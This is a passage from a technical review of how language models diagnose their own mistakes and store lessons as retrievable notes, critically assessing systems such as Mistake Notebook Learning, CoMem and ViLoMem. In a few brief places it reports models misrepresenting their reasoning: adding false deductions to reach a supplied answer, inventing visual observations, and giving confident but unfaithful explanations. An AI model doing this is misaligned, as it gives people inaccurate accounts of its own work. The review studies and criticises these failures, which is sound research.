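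Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse with this help. Its score on school maths fell from 45.0% when it was given no solution to 30.4% when it was given one, and to 19.1% when it had to write the rewritten version first. In the rewrites, it often left the real mistake in place and added false deductions later, apparently to make the final answer match the one it had been given. On its own, it could correctly solve the problem shown as an example, including the step in question. Across all the models, being able to solve a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution.

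An analyst who sees the correct answer may argue towards it. On the discount question, this could produce a rule to subtract two points. STaR's hints carry the same risk. Withholding the answer avoids this risk but gives the analyst less evidence about what went wrong.

### What a correct location is worth

Tyen and colleagues also tested whether PaLM 2 could correct its wrong answers when given the location of the mistake. The model went back to just before the marked step, wrote a new version of that step and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Going back to a randomly chosen step corrected between 5% and 22%, so the location helped considerably, but some of the gain came from trying again. They conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Correcting them also remained difficult, since more than half of the wrong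 answers on every task stayed wrong even when the model was given the correct location.

In those experiments, people or a program supplied the error's location. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had the model find its own first error after an outside check had shown that its answer was wrong. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. When the models had written their reasoning as separate thoughts, they picked a point with no error before it in 60% to 80% of cases. With ordinary free-flowing reasoning, they did so in only 30% to 45% of cases, because they tended to pick a point after the first error. New attempts from an error-free starting point were two to four times as likely to succeed.

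A model could get a perfect score by always blaming the first step, since no step comes before it. This doesn't explain the larger models' results, because their choices clustered around the true location of the error, but the smaller models' choices were more scattered. Three frontier models judged the "true" location, and all three agreed only 51% of the time. Easy problems may also be easier to diagnose and easier to fix, which would inflate the two-to-four-fold difference. Still, numbering the steps as the solver writes them takes little effort, and it seems to help the solver analyse its own work.

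### Sorting errors into kinds

A category connects one failure to others like it. Developers can write the list of categories in advance or have a model draw it up from the failures. In *PragReST* (2026), a project on implied meaning in language, a model read batches of wrong answers, together with the correct answers and the reasoning behind each attempt, and proposed recurring types of error. One type was failing to connect a joke or figure of speech with its intended meaning.

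An analyst who reads several failures together can tell a one-off slip from a recurring error. If the solver adds successive discounts once, that may be a slip, but if it also adds successive tax rises and pay cuts, it has a general misconception, and one note can cover all three. The risk is that the analyst groups different errors together. A batch of wrong answers to the discount question could include one where the solver correctly found 0.72 and then reported 72%, and a note about multiplying fractions would not correct that mistake.

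Fine distinctions are unreliable. Rahman and colleagues prepared 88 categories in ten families and had two Gemini models sort mistakes that people had already located. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. The two models scored 0.66 on the family but only 0.30 on the exact category. When two strong models can't agree on the exact type of an error, a system shouldn't build its notes around that type. (With images there is an earlier split to make, between misreading the picture and reasoning badly about it.)

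### Is the stated cause the real one?

A model doesn't keep a record of why it wrote a step. When it later explains the step, it generates new text from the question, the trajectory and whatever label it has. The explanation may be right, or it may fit the facts but have nothing to do with the error. Knowing the correct answer makes a false explanation of this kind easier to produce, because the model can pick any difference between its answer and the correct one and call it the cause.

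In Lee's *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to match three handwritten answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right, below the 33% expected from guessing, and stated an average confidence of 88%. After seeing the true ages, it mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. Lee treats these as articulate diagnoses that don't reflect the quality of the model's judgement. But the diagnosis could well be true, since the model had attributed the teenager's answer to an adult 90% of the time. Nothing carried over between sessions, so the explanations could not improve later answers. With only three texts, the study provides little evidence about explanations in general.

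A proper test needs an intervention. If the analysis blames step *k*, we can keep everything before it, change only that step, let the solver continue many times, and compare:

Δ = P(correct | x, s₁…sₖ₋₁, s′ₖ) − P(correct | x, s₁…sₖ₋₁, sₖ)

Here x is the question, sₖ is the original step and s′ₖ is the changed one. Suppose the solver reaches the answer 28% in 27 of 30 continuations with the changed step and in 3 of 30 with the original. Then Δ is 0.8, and the step clearly mattered. If Δ is near 0, either the analyst blamed the wrong step or the solver repeats the mistake later.

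A corrected step can reveal the answer. Inserting "0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72" leaves the solver almost nothing to do. It's fairer to have the solver rewrite the step itself, and to run the same procedure on a random step for comparison, as Tyen and colleagues did.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on successful reasoning. They replaced a step with an incompatible one, had the model redo everything after it, and estimated how much the right answer had depended on the original step. On ten questions, the average score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many steps made little difference to the result. An analyst can therefore correctly identify an error in the reasoning but wrongly blame it for the wrong answer.

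Changing a step tests where the error is, but not what caused it. If the analysis claims that the word "total" misled the solver into adding, we can test this by rewording the question without "total" and checking whether the error goes away. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of experiment. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them that way. When the investigating agent, a separate model, renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

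That is strong evidence about the cause, and it came from outside the model that made the mistake. Each investigation involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2, which is reasonable for a recurring error. Karvonen and colleagues relied on the measured effect of each edit rather than treating the written explanations as ground truth, because many explanations were probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, which improved the models' predictions in new settings. Training the models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results.

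Other work suggests that self-explanation improves with model size. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own classification of it. Larger models were much more likely to produce an edit that changed the classification. The tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, were simpler than explaining a failed chain of reasoning.

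A remedy can still work when the stated cause of the error is wrong. The advice to multiply the remaining fractions helps with successive discounts whether the solver misread the question, was careless or held a misconception. The cause matters more when the lesson must apply to a different kind of question. If Gemma's analysis had blamed a poor grasp of rounding, the resulting note would have been about rounding, and Gemma would have made the same mistake on the next function with misleading names.

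### Why a second analysis repeats the first

If the first analysis doesn't help, a second may not either, because it comes from the same weights and nearly the same input. If a model gives its most common diagnosis 80% of the time, three independent analyses will all give that diagnosis 51% of the time. In practice the analyses aren't independent, because the loop usually leaves earlier ones in the input, and a model tends to continue in line with what is already there. A new failed attempt adds little if it contains the same mistake and gets the same verdict.

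Tyen and colleagues found a similar problem with single steps. When PaLM 2 rewrote a step that was known to be wrong, it often produced exactly the same text, even on a setting that makes outputs more varied. They had to allow up to eight tries to get a different step.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) measured repetition across whole attempts. Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, wrote new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Each model had eight sessions of four items. Three judge models rejected items that were unclear, too complicated, too close to existing questions or lacking an obvious wrong answer. Only 59 of the 256 first attempts passed. The model then explained each failure, wrote itself advice as keywords, an explanation or instructions, and tried again. In a fourth condition,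 it just replaced the failed items.

Of the 567 second attempts that also failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as the first. That is about 11 points above the 74.7% we would expect if the second failures were drawn at random from the overall mix for the same task and type of advice. The chance level is high because a few kinds of failure were so common. The 85.4% also excludes second attempts that succeeded, and the average share of valid items per session rose from 23% to 44%.

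On this task, writing an analysis did little to stop a model from making the same kind of mistake again. Without advice, 88.8% of the failed second attempts repeated the original kind of failure. With advice, 83.6% to 84.7% did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Retrying without advice also corrected about as many items as retrying with keywords or instructions. Full explanations corrected somewhat more on average, but the improvement wasn't significant in six of the eight models. The human graders agreed only moderately with the judge models, so the percentages are approximate.

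Models can also defend a mistake while appearing to re-examine it. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines 293 failed attempts at visual puzzles by three open vision-language models. The models questioned the decisive wrong belief in 89% of the attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. In 74%, the model reported seeing something that wasn't in the image. The 7.5% figure is low partly because the sample contains only failures, and an attempt that dropped its wrong belief in time would often have succeeded. The invented observations are a bigger problem for error analysis, because an analyst that trusts the trajectory will treat them as evidence.

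New information, such as an error message, a successful attempt for comparison, or a different model's opinion, should help more than another request to reflect. CoMem is one attempt to deal with repeated reflections in a system's memory.

A more specific instruction may also help. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, mostly because the models' checks repeated their earlier reasoning. The team cut each trajectory off after the first wrong answer and prompted the model, with examples, to identify the cause, consider what would have happened otherwise and change its strategy. This corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69%. Some of these would have been corrected on any new attempt, and asking for the cause of a failure also reveals that the answer was wrong. But in Tao and colleagues' experiment, telling the model only that its answer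 was wrong corrected at most 41%. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

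## Storing lessons as notes and retrieving them

A lesson from the discount question helps on a later question only if the system stores it and retrieves it when that question comes up. Developers of a notebook have to decide what goes into each note and how the system finds the relevant notes for a new question. They also need a way to remove bad notes, since analysts often blame the wrong step or the wrong cause.

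Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked through all of these decisions in detail in *Mistake Notebook Learning*. Their system has an acceptance test, which most notebooks lack. Normally, the same model answers the questions and writes the notes.

### One round of Mistake Notebook Learning

The system needs training questions with an answer key, and the model's weights stay fixed. It takes the questions in batches of 16 and runs the same seven steps on each batch.

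1. Answer: the solver answers all 16 questions, with any relevant notes from earlier batches in its input.
2. Group: the analyst reads the 16 questions together and gives each one a subject, naming the field, the type of problem and the method. The prompt rejects "number theory" as too broad.
3. Abstract: the system keeps the wrong answers, and the analyst looks for a shared error within each subject. If one database query has ">" where it needs ">=", and another has "<" where it needs "<=", the shared error is confusing strict with non-strict inequalities.
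4. Write: the analyst writes a five-part note for each subject that had errors.
5. Merge: if the notebook already has a note on a similar subject, the analyst combines the two. Otherwise it files the new note separately.
6. Rerun: the solver answers all 16 questions again with the changed notebook.
7. Accept or reject: the system keeps the changes only if more answers improved than got worse. A tie means rejection.

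For the discount question, the five parts of the note might read as follows.

| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Corrected examples | The original question, the wrong answer (30%), the right answer (28%) and its working |
| Correct approach | Multiply the fractions that remain: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Mistake summary | The solver added percentages of different amounts |
| Generalisable strategy | Before adding percentages, check that they apply to the same amount |
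| Anti-patterns | Do not multiply when both percentages apply to one amount, such as a 20% tip and a 10% tax on the same bill |

The last part, the anti-patterns, is the most unusual. Su and colleagues ask for situations in which following the advice would be wrong, and for signs that it doesn't fit. These are hard for the analyst to identify because it is given only failures from before the note existed, so it has no examples of the note being misapplied. In the paper's three sample notes, most of the anti-patterns just restate the mistake, such as "Never skip SELECT clause" in a note about database queries. Only one note gives a clear limit, which is that its method for prime numbers doesn't work for composite ones.

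### How a new question finds a note

The system uses an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It compares the vector of the new question, φ(x), with the vector of each stored subject, φ(s), by cosine similarity:

cos(x, s) = φ(x) · φ(s) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(s)‖)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With vectors of two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a subject at (0.6, 0.8), and of 0 to a subject at (−0.6, 0.8). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The system takes the *k* most similar subjects, drops any below a set threshold, and pastes the notes for the rest above the question.

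A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the note applies. The question about a tip and a tax on one bill would probably score highly against the subject of successive percentage changes, although adding the percentages is correct there. The prompt therefore instructs the solver to state before answering whether each note is applicable, partially applicable or irrelevant. This leaves the decision to the model that made the original mistake, and solvers sometimes misapply notes.

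The system may also miss the right note, because a question about a coat on sale may share few words with a subject like "sequential percentage changes, solved by multiplying fractions". Su and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between concrete questions and abstract subjects. They avoid it when merging notes by comparing subjects with subjects.

A system can also search its notes by the solver's reasoning as well as the question. Yamazaki, Takeda and colleagues (2025), in *PRICoT*, had a model answer training questions and write a one-sentence principle from each attempt, right or wrong. They stored each principle under an embedding of the question and the reasoning together. At test time, the model makes a first attempt, the system retrieves principles from similar attempts, and the model answers again. This suits error notes because questions on unrelated topics can lead to the same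 mistake.

The gains were small. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 49.0% on its first attempt, 51.0% with principles from failures and 51.2% with principles from successes. The test had 198 questions, so a gain of two points means four more correct answers. The baselines in that comparison answered only once, so part of the gain could come from having a second attempt.

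### Results on maths and database questions

Su and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and two much larger ones. The table shows the small model's results on GSM8K (school maths) and on Spider and KaggleDBQA, which require turning questions into database queries. Of the two rival systems, Memento stores past cases whole, and Training-Free GRPO stores lessons from comparing groups of attempts. Both had access to the correct answers during learning.

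| Method, with Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | Spider | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notebook | 91.8% | 68.9% | 19.0% |
| Memento | not reported | 67.3% | 15.1% |
| Training-Free GRPO | 91.2% | 70.1% | 22.1% |
| Mistake Notebook Learning | 93.9% | 71.7% | 28.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.3% | 79.0% | not reported |

Spider is a better test than GSM8K for comparing the notebook with fine-tuning, because it leaves more room for improvement. Fine-tuning gained 10.1 points on Spider and the notebook gained 2.8. The paper's headline comparison is on GSM8K, where the two methods differ by only about five questions out of 1,319. But fine-tuning gained just 2.5 points there, because the model already got almost every question right.

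On GSM8K, building the notebook took about half as long as fine-tuning and cost roughly $1, compared with $2 for fine-tuning. The $1 doesn't include the cost of processing the notes, which add text to the input of every later question.

KaggleDBQA has only 87 training questions, too few for much fine-tuning, and the notebook did well there. With the notebook, the model answered about 17 more of the 185 test questions correctly than without it, a gap at the edge of what chance could produce. The notebook's lead over Memento is clearer, while its lead over Training-Free GRPO is about 11 questions and could be luck. The order changed with Qwen3-Max, the strongest of the three models. Training-Free GRPO scored 47.5%, Memento 47.0% and the notebook 45.9%, against 40.0% with no notebook.

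The competition maths results are weak evidence either way because each test had only 30 questions. Qwen3-8B's rise from 30% to 33% on the 2024 test is one more correct answer.

In one of the paper's examples of a successful correction, the model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The problem asks for the sum of the squares of a list of positive integers that add up to 30, with 9 as the only mode and a whole-number median that isn't in the list. With a note in its input, the model proposed 1, 3, 8, 9, 9 and stated that the median, 8, was not in the list, although it is. The squares of those numbers happen to add up to 236, the same total as for the valid list 5, 7, 9, 9, so the attempt was marked correct.

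Qwen3-8B scored 28% on KaggleDBQA with its own notes and 31% with notes written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, a difference of about six questions. Its score on the 2025 competition paper was the same with either set. The self-written notes therefore did about as well as those from the stronger model.

### What the acceptance test lets through

The test that Su and colleagues call "empirical hold-out evaluation" reruns the questions that the notes came from, so it holds nothing out. The prompt for writing a note also asks for the original question and its correct answer, so the note retrieved on the rerun may contain the solution. One sample note includes a question about the smallest number of matches that gives 2,015 different scores, and its answer, 62. A note like this would pass the test even if its general advice were useless.

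The training figures fit this explanation. After one pass through KaggleDBQA, accuracy had risen by 40 points on the training questions, from 20.7% to 60.9%, and by 9 points on the test questions. Some gap is normal for any method that learns from examples, but the acceptance test measured only performance on the training questions. Further passes added more notes and raised training accuracy to 66.6%, while test accuracy fell to 23.2% after the second pass and rose to 26.4% after the third.

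A useless update can also pass by chance. Suppose a batch has 16 questions, the solver gets each one right 75% of the time, independently on each run, and the new notes have no effect. A given question goes from wrong to right with probability 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75%, and from right to wrong with the same probability. Over 16 questions, the gains equal the losses about 16% of the time. The other 84% splits evenly between net gains and net losses, so the update passes about 42% of the time if ties count as failures, and about 58% if ties are accepted. The same calculation works for updates that do help or harm.

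| True effect of the update on accuracy | Passes if ties fail | Passes if ties are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it from 75% to 70% | 30% | 45% |
| None | 42% | 58% |
| Raises it from 75% to 80% | 55% | 71% |

The strict rule only weakly favours good updates over bad ones. A batch also passes or fails as a whole, so a harmful note on one subject can be accepted along with a helpful note on another.

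In practice the test may be even more lenient. Su and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where the same input should give nearly the same answer each time. Most changes in answers will therefore come from questions whose input has changed. Those are mainly the questions that failed, because the new notes are about their subjects, and a failed question can only stay wrong or improve. If four questions failed, and adding irrelevant text had a 25% chance of correcting each answer, a useless update would pass 68% of the time.

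The paper also describes the improvement as monotonic, meaning that performance never falls from one update to the next. That holds only for the current batch when it is tested. The system doesn't retest earlier batches, so a merge that helps batch five can damage a note that batch two depended on.

A separate validation set, made up of questions that the analyst never sees, would fix the leak, because a note that only gives away the answer to an old question wouldn't help on new ones. Useless updates could still pass by chance, however. If any net improvement were enough, a useless update would pass about 47% of the time with 100 validation questions. To keep that chance below 5%, developers would have to require a net gain of at least 11 questions, and then an update that truly adds five percentage points would pass only about 18% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the required gain would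 fall to 3.3% of the questions (33), and the same update would pass about 83% of the time.

Few projects have 1,000 labelled questions to spare, and KaggleDBQA has only 87 for training. A note on a narrow subject also needs validation questions on that subject. Otherwise the system never retrieves the note, and the results are the same with and without it. If developers reuse the validation set for many updates, some updates will pass by fitting the quirks of that set, so developers still need a third set for the final measurement.

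### CoMem: predicting a failure from two old ones

In Mistake Notebook Learning, the analyst writes each note as general advice before seeing the next question. CoMem (Shen et al., October 2026) instead stores the failures themselves and works out the lesson when a new question arrives.

To build the bank, the system gives the model up to three attempts at each training task and has it write a reflection after each failure. The system discards tasks that the model solves on the first attempt. If a retry succeeds, the system stores the failed attempt, the reflection and the repaired solution. If all three attempts fail, it stores the last failure and its reflection. On competition maths, the bank for Qwen3-8B held 1,359 repaired failures and 1,374 unrepaired ones.

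The next step is to train a generator, an adapter on the same model, to predict mistakes. For each training task, the system finds the five most similar repaired failures and the five most similar unrepaired ones, then draws one from each group. Within a group, a case whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. The base model reads the task and the two cases, then lists up to six mistakes that someone might make on the task. If the task is to evaluate a polynomial at −2, the list might include substituting 2 or getting the sign of (−2)³ wrong.

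Shen and colleagues throw out lists of generic advice and train the adapter to make each remaining list as probable as possible, given the task and the two retrieved cases. The filter doesn't check whether the solver would really make the predicted mistakes.

For each new question, CoMem draws eight pairs of cases, and its generator writes one list of likely mistakes from each pair. The solver makes its first attempt using the question and the first list, and each later attempt using the question, all the reflections so far and the next list. An earlier design, ParamMem, trains a generator that reads only the question, so its outputs for that question differ only through random sampling. CoMem's lists also differ because its generator reads different cases for each one.

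CoMem's lists were more varied than those from an untrained model or a model trained without retrieved cases. This addresses the problem of repeated reflections, but a varied list can still miss the real error.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on competition maths (MATH), two coding tests (HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench) and two tests that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA and MuSiQue). DoT-Bank combines reflections with similar solved cases. The ParamMem row is for a version that also retrieves past trajectories.

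| Method | MATH | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 79.4% | 81.2% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 43.1% |
| Reflexion | 86.5% | 84.9% | 50.4% | 92.6% | 73.3% |
| DoT-Bank | 90.2% | 88.1% | 53.9% | 92.6% | 73.5% |
| ParamMem | 93.8% | 93.7% | 56.4% | 93.6% | 83.5% |
| CoMem | 94.7% | 95.1% | 59.7% | 94.9% | 85.6% |

The first row is not a fair baseline for the others. CoMem gives the solver up to five attempts with feedback after each one, then up to five more on the questions that are still unsolved, this time with a similar solved case in the input. On maths, the feedback tells the solver whether its answer was right, so the scores show how many questions it can solve within ten tries when something outside the model identifies the failures. (On the coding tests, the solver works only with visible or synthetic tests, and hidden tests decide the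 score.)

The table doesn't include plain retries, which could explain much of the improvement. If each retry had a 10% chance of fixing a wrong answer, four retries would raise the solver's score on MATH from 79.4% to 86.5%, the same as Reflexion's. Nine would raise it to 92.0%, above DoT-Bank's. The real rate would fall as the easier failures were fixed, but the comparison is still needed.

DoT-Bank gets the same second round of attempts as CoMem, so comparing the two best shows what the predicted mistakes add. CoMem beats DoT-Bank by 2 to 12 points. It beats ParamMem by only 1 to 3 points, and the gain on MATH is about three problems. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, CoMem ties with ParamMem on HotpotQA and is 2 points behind it on MuSiQue.

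The generator needs a fair amount of training data. With only 1,000 training examples, CoMem fell from 85.6% to 79.1% on MuSiQue, and with Qwen3-4B it dropped slightly below DoT-Bank on LiveCodeBench. A trained generator transfers to some extent. Lists from a generator trained on MATH raised Qwen3-8B's score on a set of olympiad problems to 73.1%, compared with 65.3% for DoT-Bank and 71.1% for ParamMem.

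### Three simpler notebooks

ReasoningBank stores up to three short items from each attempt, whether it succeeded or failed. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. Ouyang and colleagues index each item by an embedding of the task that produced it, so the system compares a new task with old tasks and avoids the mismatch that comes from comparing questions with abstract subjects. One agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without stored items, it looked at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the wrong date. With items from a related task, it opened the full order history.

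Nothing in the system merges, tests or deletes items, so the bank only grows, and it becomes important to retrieve few of them. ReasoningBank succeeded on 49.7% of the shopping tasks when it retrieved items from one past task, but on 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% when it retrieved items from two, three and four. The extra tasks were less similar to the new one, and their advice may have conflicted.

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) keeps a single document instead of a collection of notes. After each answer, the model reads the document, the question and its own answer, then writes a new version of the document. This version goes into the input for the next question. A second variant retrieves the three most similar past questions and the model's answers to them, then updates the document before answering.

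In the Game of 24, the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with the system's instructions but an empty document, and 99% with the second variant. Early on, the model had written a short program that tries every combination, and it could reuse this program from the document on later puzzles. The result shows how useful a stored solution can be, but the program came from a success rather than an analysis of a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and went from 12% to 14%. Small models also gained little, because they produced too few correct solutions to make the document useful.

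Each rewrite of the whole document risks losing details. ACE, Zhang and colleagues' playbook system, reduces this risk by keeping the playbook as a list of separate entries. The analyst proposes additions or edits to individual entries, and ordinary software merges them into the list, leaving the other entries untouched. Each entry also has counts of how often the model marked it as helpful or harmful.

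| System | What it stores | How the store changes | What the solver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake Notebook Learning | One five-part note per subject | Merges notes, then tests them on the same batch | Notes on similar subjects |
| CoMem | Whole failures, repaired or not | Stays fixed after training | Predicted mistakes for this question |
| ReasoningBank | Up to three short items per attempt | Only adds items | Items from the most similar past task |
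| Dynamic Cheatsheet | One document of strategies and code | The model rewrites the document | The whole document |
| ACE | A list of separate entries | Adds or edits single entries | The whole list |

### Single cases or general rules

The main design choice is how much of the original failure to keep. A whole case preserves details whose importance the analyst missed, but it is long and includes much that doesn't matter for the next question. A rule is short and covers more questions, but if the analyst generalised wrongly, the evidence that would expose the mistake is gone. For example, the rule "Multiply the fractions that remain" is right for the discount question but wrong for the tip and the tax, and someone who could see the original question might notice the difference.

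Ouyang and colleagues ran the best comparison, because they used the same retrieval method for three kinds of memory: whole trajectories, workflows (routines taken from successful attempts), and ReasoningBank. The figures are success rates on 684 web-browsing tasks.

| Model | No memory | Whole trajectories | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
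| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Short lessons did best with all three models. They also used fewer tokens per task than whole trajectories, about 53,000 against 58,500. But ReasoningBank learned from both successes and failures, while the two rival memories learned only from successes, so the table mixes the effect of the memory's format with the effect of including failures. Ouyang and colleagues separated the two effects on the shopping tasks. With successes alone, ReasoningBank reached 46.5%, workflows 44.4% and whole trajectories 40.6%. Adding failures raised ReasoningBank by 3.2 points and whole trajectories by 1.1, but lowered workflows by 2.2. Each of these changes amounts to only two to six of the 187 tasks, but the pattern is plausible, because a failed trajectory with no explanation could easily lead the solver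 to copy the mistake.

The KaggleDBQA results suggest that whether notes work better than whole cases depends on the model. Memento's whole cases lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 19.0% to 15.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 23.8% to 19.4%, while Su and colleagues' notes raised both scores. Qwen3-Max did about equally well with either. A strong model may be able to infer the rule from a case as it reads, which would leave less reason to write the rule down in advance.

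Su and colleagues also varied how many questions the analyst reads at once. Qwen3-8B scored 24.0% on KaggleDBQA with a final notebook of 69 notes when the analyst read one question at a time, and 28.0% with 23 notes when it read batches of 16. They attribute the improvement to the analyst generalising better from several failures, which is reasonable, but batch size also changes the acceptance test. With a batch of one, a note passes if it fixes the one question it came from, and the system never checks whether it harms any others.

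Their five-part note keeps corrected examples next to the general strategy instead of choosing between them, although the results can't show which part helped. CoMem goes further and waits to generalise until the new question is known, which requires training a generator and running it eight times per question. For most projects, I expect short rules linked to the original case to be the sensible default, because a developer can then check a suspicious rule against the failure behind it. The solver can still ignore the rule, and some evidence suggests that models rely less on condensed lessons than on whole cases.

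## Error notes for vision-language models

A vision-language model can misread an image before it starts to reason. If the discount question comes as a photo of a shop sign, the solver may read "10%" as "16%", multiply 0.80 by 0.84, and answer 32.8%. The calculation is correct for those numbers, so an analyst that reads only the text of the trajectory will find no error. A note about multiplying the remaining fractions won't help, because the solver already did that.

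### Perceptual and logical errors

A perceptual error is a misreading of the picture, while a logical error is bad reasoning about a picture the model read correctly. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) lists five kinds of perceptual error: naming the wrong object, getting an attribute such as colour wrong, mistaking where objects are relative to each other, miscounting, and misreading text.

A written rule helps less with perceptual errors. A note can remind the model of a rule it already has, as in the original discount question, but it can't restore a detail that the model never picked up. The language model works from vectors that another network made from the image, and if those vectors don't distinguish 10 from 16, a note can't help the model tell them apart. A note can help when the vectors contain the detail but the solver looked in the wrong place or misinterpreted it. For example,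 a solver that measures a pencil by reading the ruler at the pencil's tip will benefit from a reminder to check that the other end is at zero.

Perceptual errors are common even in models trained to reason. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that they made up most of the failures of one such model, Vision-R1. The paper also tested how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged claims about an image at different points in its reasoning. The model's score fell towards 0.5, the level of guessing, as the reasoning went on. It seems to use the image less as its text gets longer.

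The analyst therefore has to identify the kind of error. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MMErroR* with 1,997 chains of reasoning about images, each containing one error inserted by GPT-5. Twelve models had to say whether the error came from misreading the image, misusing knowledge, misunderstanding the question or reasoning badly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, at 66.7%, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%. Misused knowledge accounted for 44% of the errors, so always giving that answer would have beaten three of the models. When the models could also answer that there was no error, Gemini's score fell to 61.4%.

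These errors were planted, and a model's own errors may be harder to diagnose. Shi and colleagues found that models were better at naming the error on questions they could answer themselves, whereas self-generated analysis covers questions the model got wrong. A model that has the correct answer when it analyzes an error does start with more information, though.

### ViLoMem: separate notes for seeing and reasoning

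*ViLoMem* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps two sets of notes, one for each kind of error. The system answers test questions in order and checks each answer against the key. After a wrong answer, two analyzers run in parallel, both with access to the correct answer.

The visual analyst is a vision-language model. It describes the image, compares its description with the trajectory, and writes a one- or two-sentence note if it finds a misreading of the image. The logical analyst is a text-only model that looks for faulty reasoning. The system merges each new note with a similar existing one or files it separately. It stores the source image with each visual note.

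With the misread shop sign, the logical analyst would find a correct multiplication but a wrong answer, and might report a reasoning flaw that doesn't exist. Bo and colleagues report that when the solver describes a complex diagram badly, the analysts have trouble finding a clear visual error and tend to attribute the mistake to the reasoning.

Retrieval also has to take the image into account. "What is the highest value?" could be about a bar chart or a thermometer, so similar wording doesn't mean that the same note applies. Similar pictures aren't enough either, because one question about a kitchen may be about counting stools and another about reading the clock. ViLoMem therefore searches its visual notes in two stages:

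1. An embedding model compares the new image with the stored images and keeps the closest ones.
2. A text embedding model compares the new question, plus a short analysis of its subject, with the notes attached to those images. The system keeps the most similar notes above a threshold.

For logical notes, it compares only text.

The solver can optionally receive an attention map as a second image. A small vision-language model makes this map, a heatmap over the new image that highlights areas where earlier mistakes suggest the solver may go wrong.

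The table shows some of the results. MathVision and MathVista test maths with diagrams, MMMU has college-level questions on many subjects, HallusionBench tests whether models are misled by visual illusions or invent details, and RealWorldQA has questions about everyday scenes.

| Solver and test | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MathVision | 46.1% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
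| GPT-4.1, MMMU | 74.0% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, HallusionBench | 58.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, MMMU | 78.7% | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, RealWorldQA | 79.3% | 78.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMMU | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MathVista | 77.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |

The largest gain was on MathVision, where the notes helped GPT-4.1 answer about 20 more of the 304 questions correctly. Across all six tests (the sixth, MMStar, covers general visual understanding), the notes raised average scores with step-by-step prompting by 2.9 points for GPT-4.1, 1.7 for the 8B model and 1.1 for the 235B model.

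On HallusionBench, GPT-4.1 gained 16.8 points in total, but 15.9 of those came with step-by-step prompting, before the model had any notes. Some of the 15.9 points may come from a difference in scoring rather than the prompt, because Bo and colleagues took the 58.5% baseline from a public leaderboard and measured the other two scores themselves. With another model, GLM-4.1V, step-by-step prompting changed the score only from 73.1% to 72.8%.

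On RealWorldQA, the 235B model scored lower with step-by-step prompting than with the plain prompt, and lower still with notes, answering about 11 fewer of the 765 questions correctly than with step-by-step prompting. Step-by-step prompting also lowered its scores on MMMU, MathVista and MMStar, so comparing the notes only with that prompt overstates their benefit. Compared with the plain prompt, the notes raised its score by 0.7 points on MMMU and by almost nothing on MathVista.

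Large Qwen models wrote these notes for every solver, including GPT-4.1 and the 8B model, so most of the notes are not self-generated. The 235B solver, which wrote its own visual notes, gained the least, although it also had less room to improve on most of the tests.

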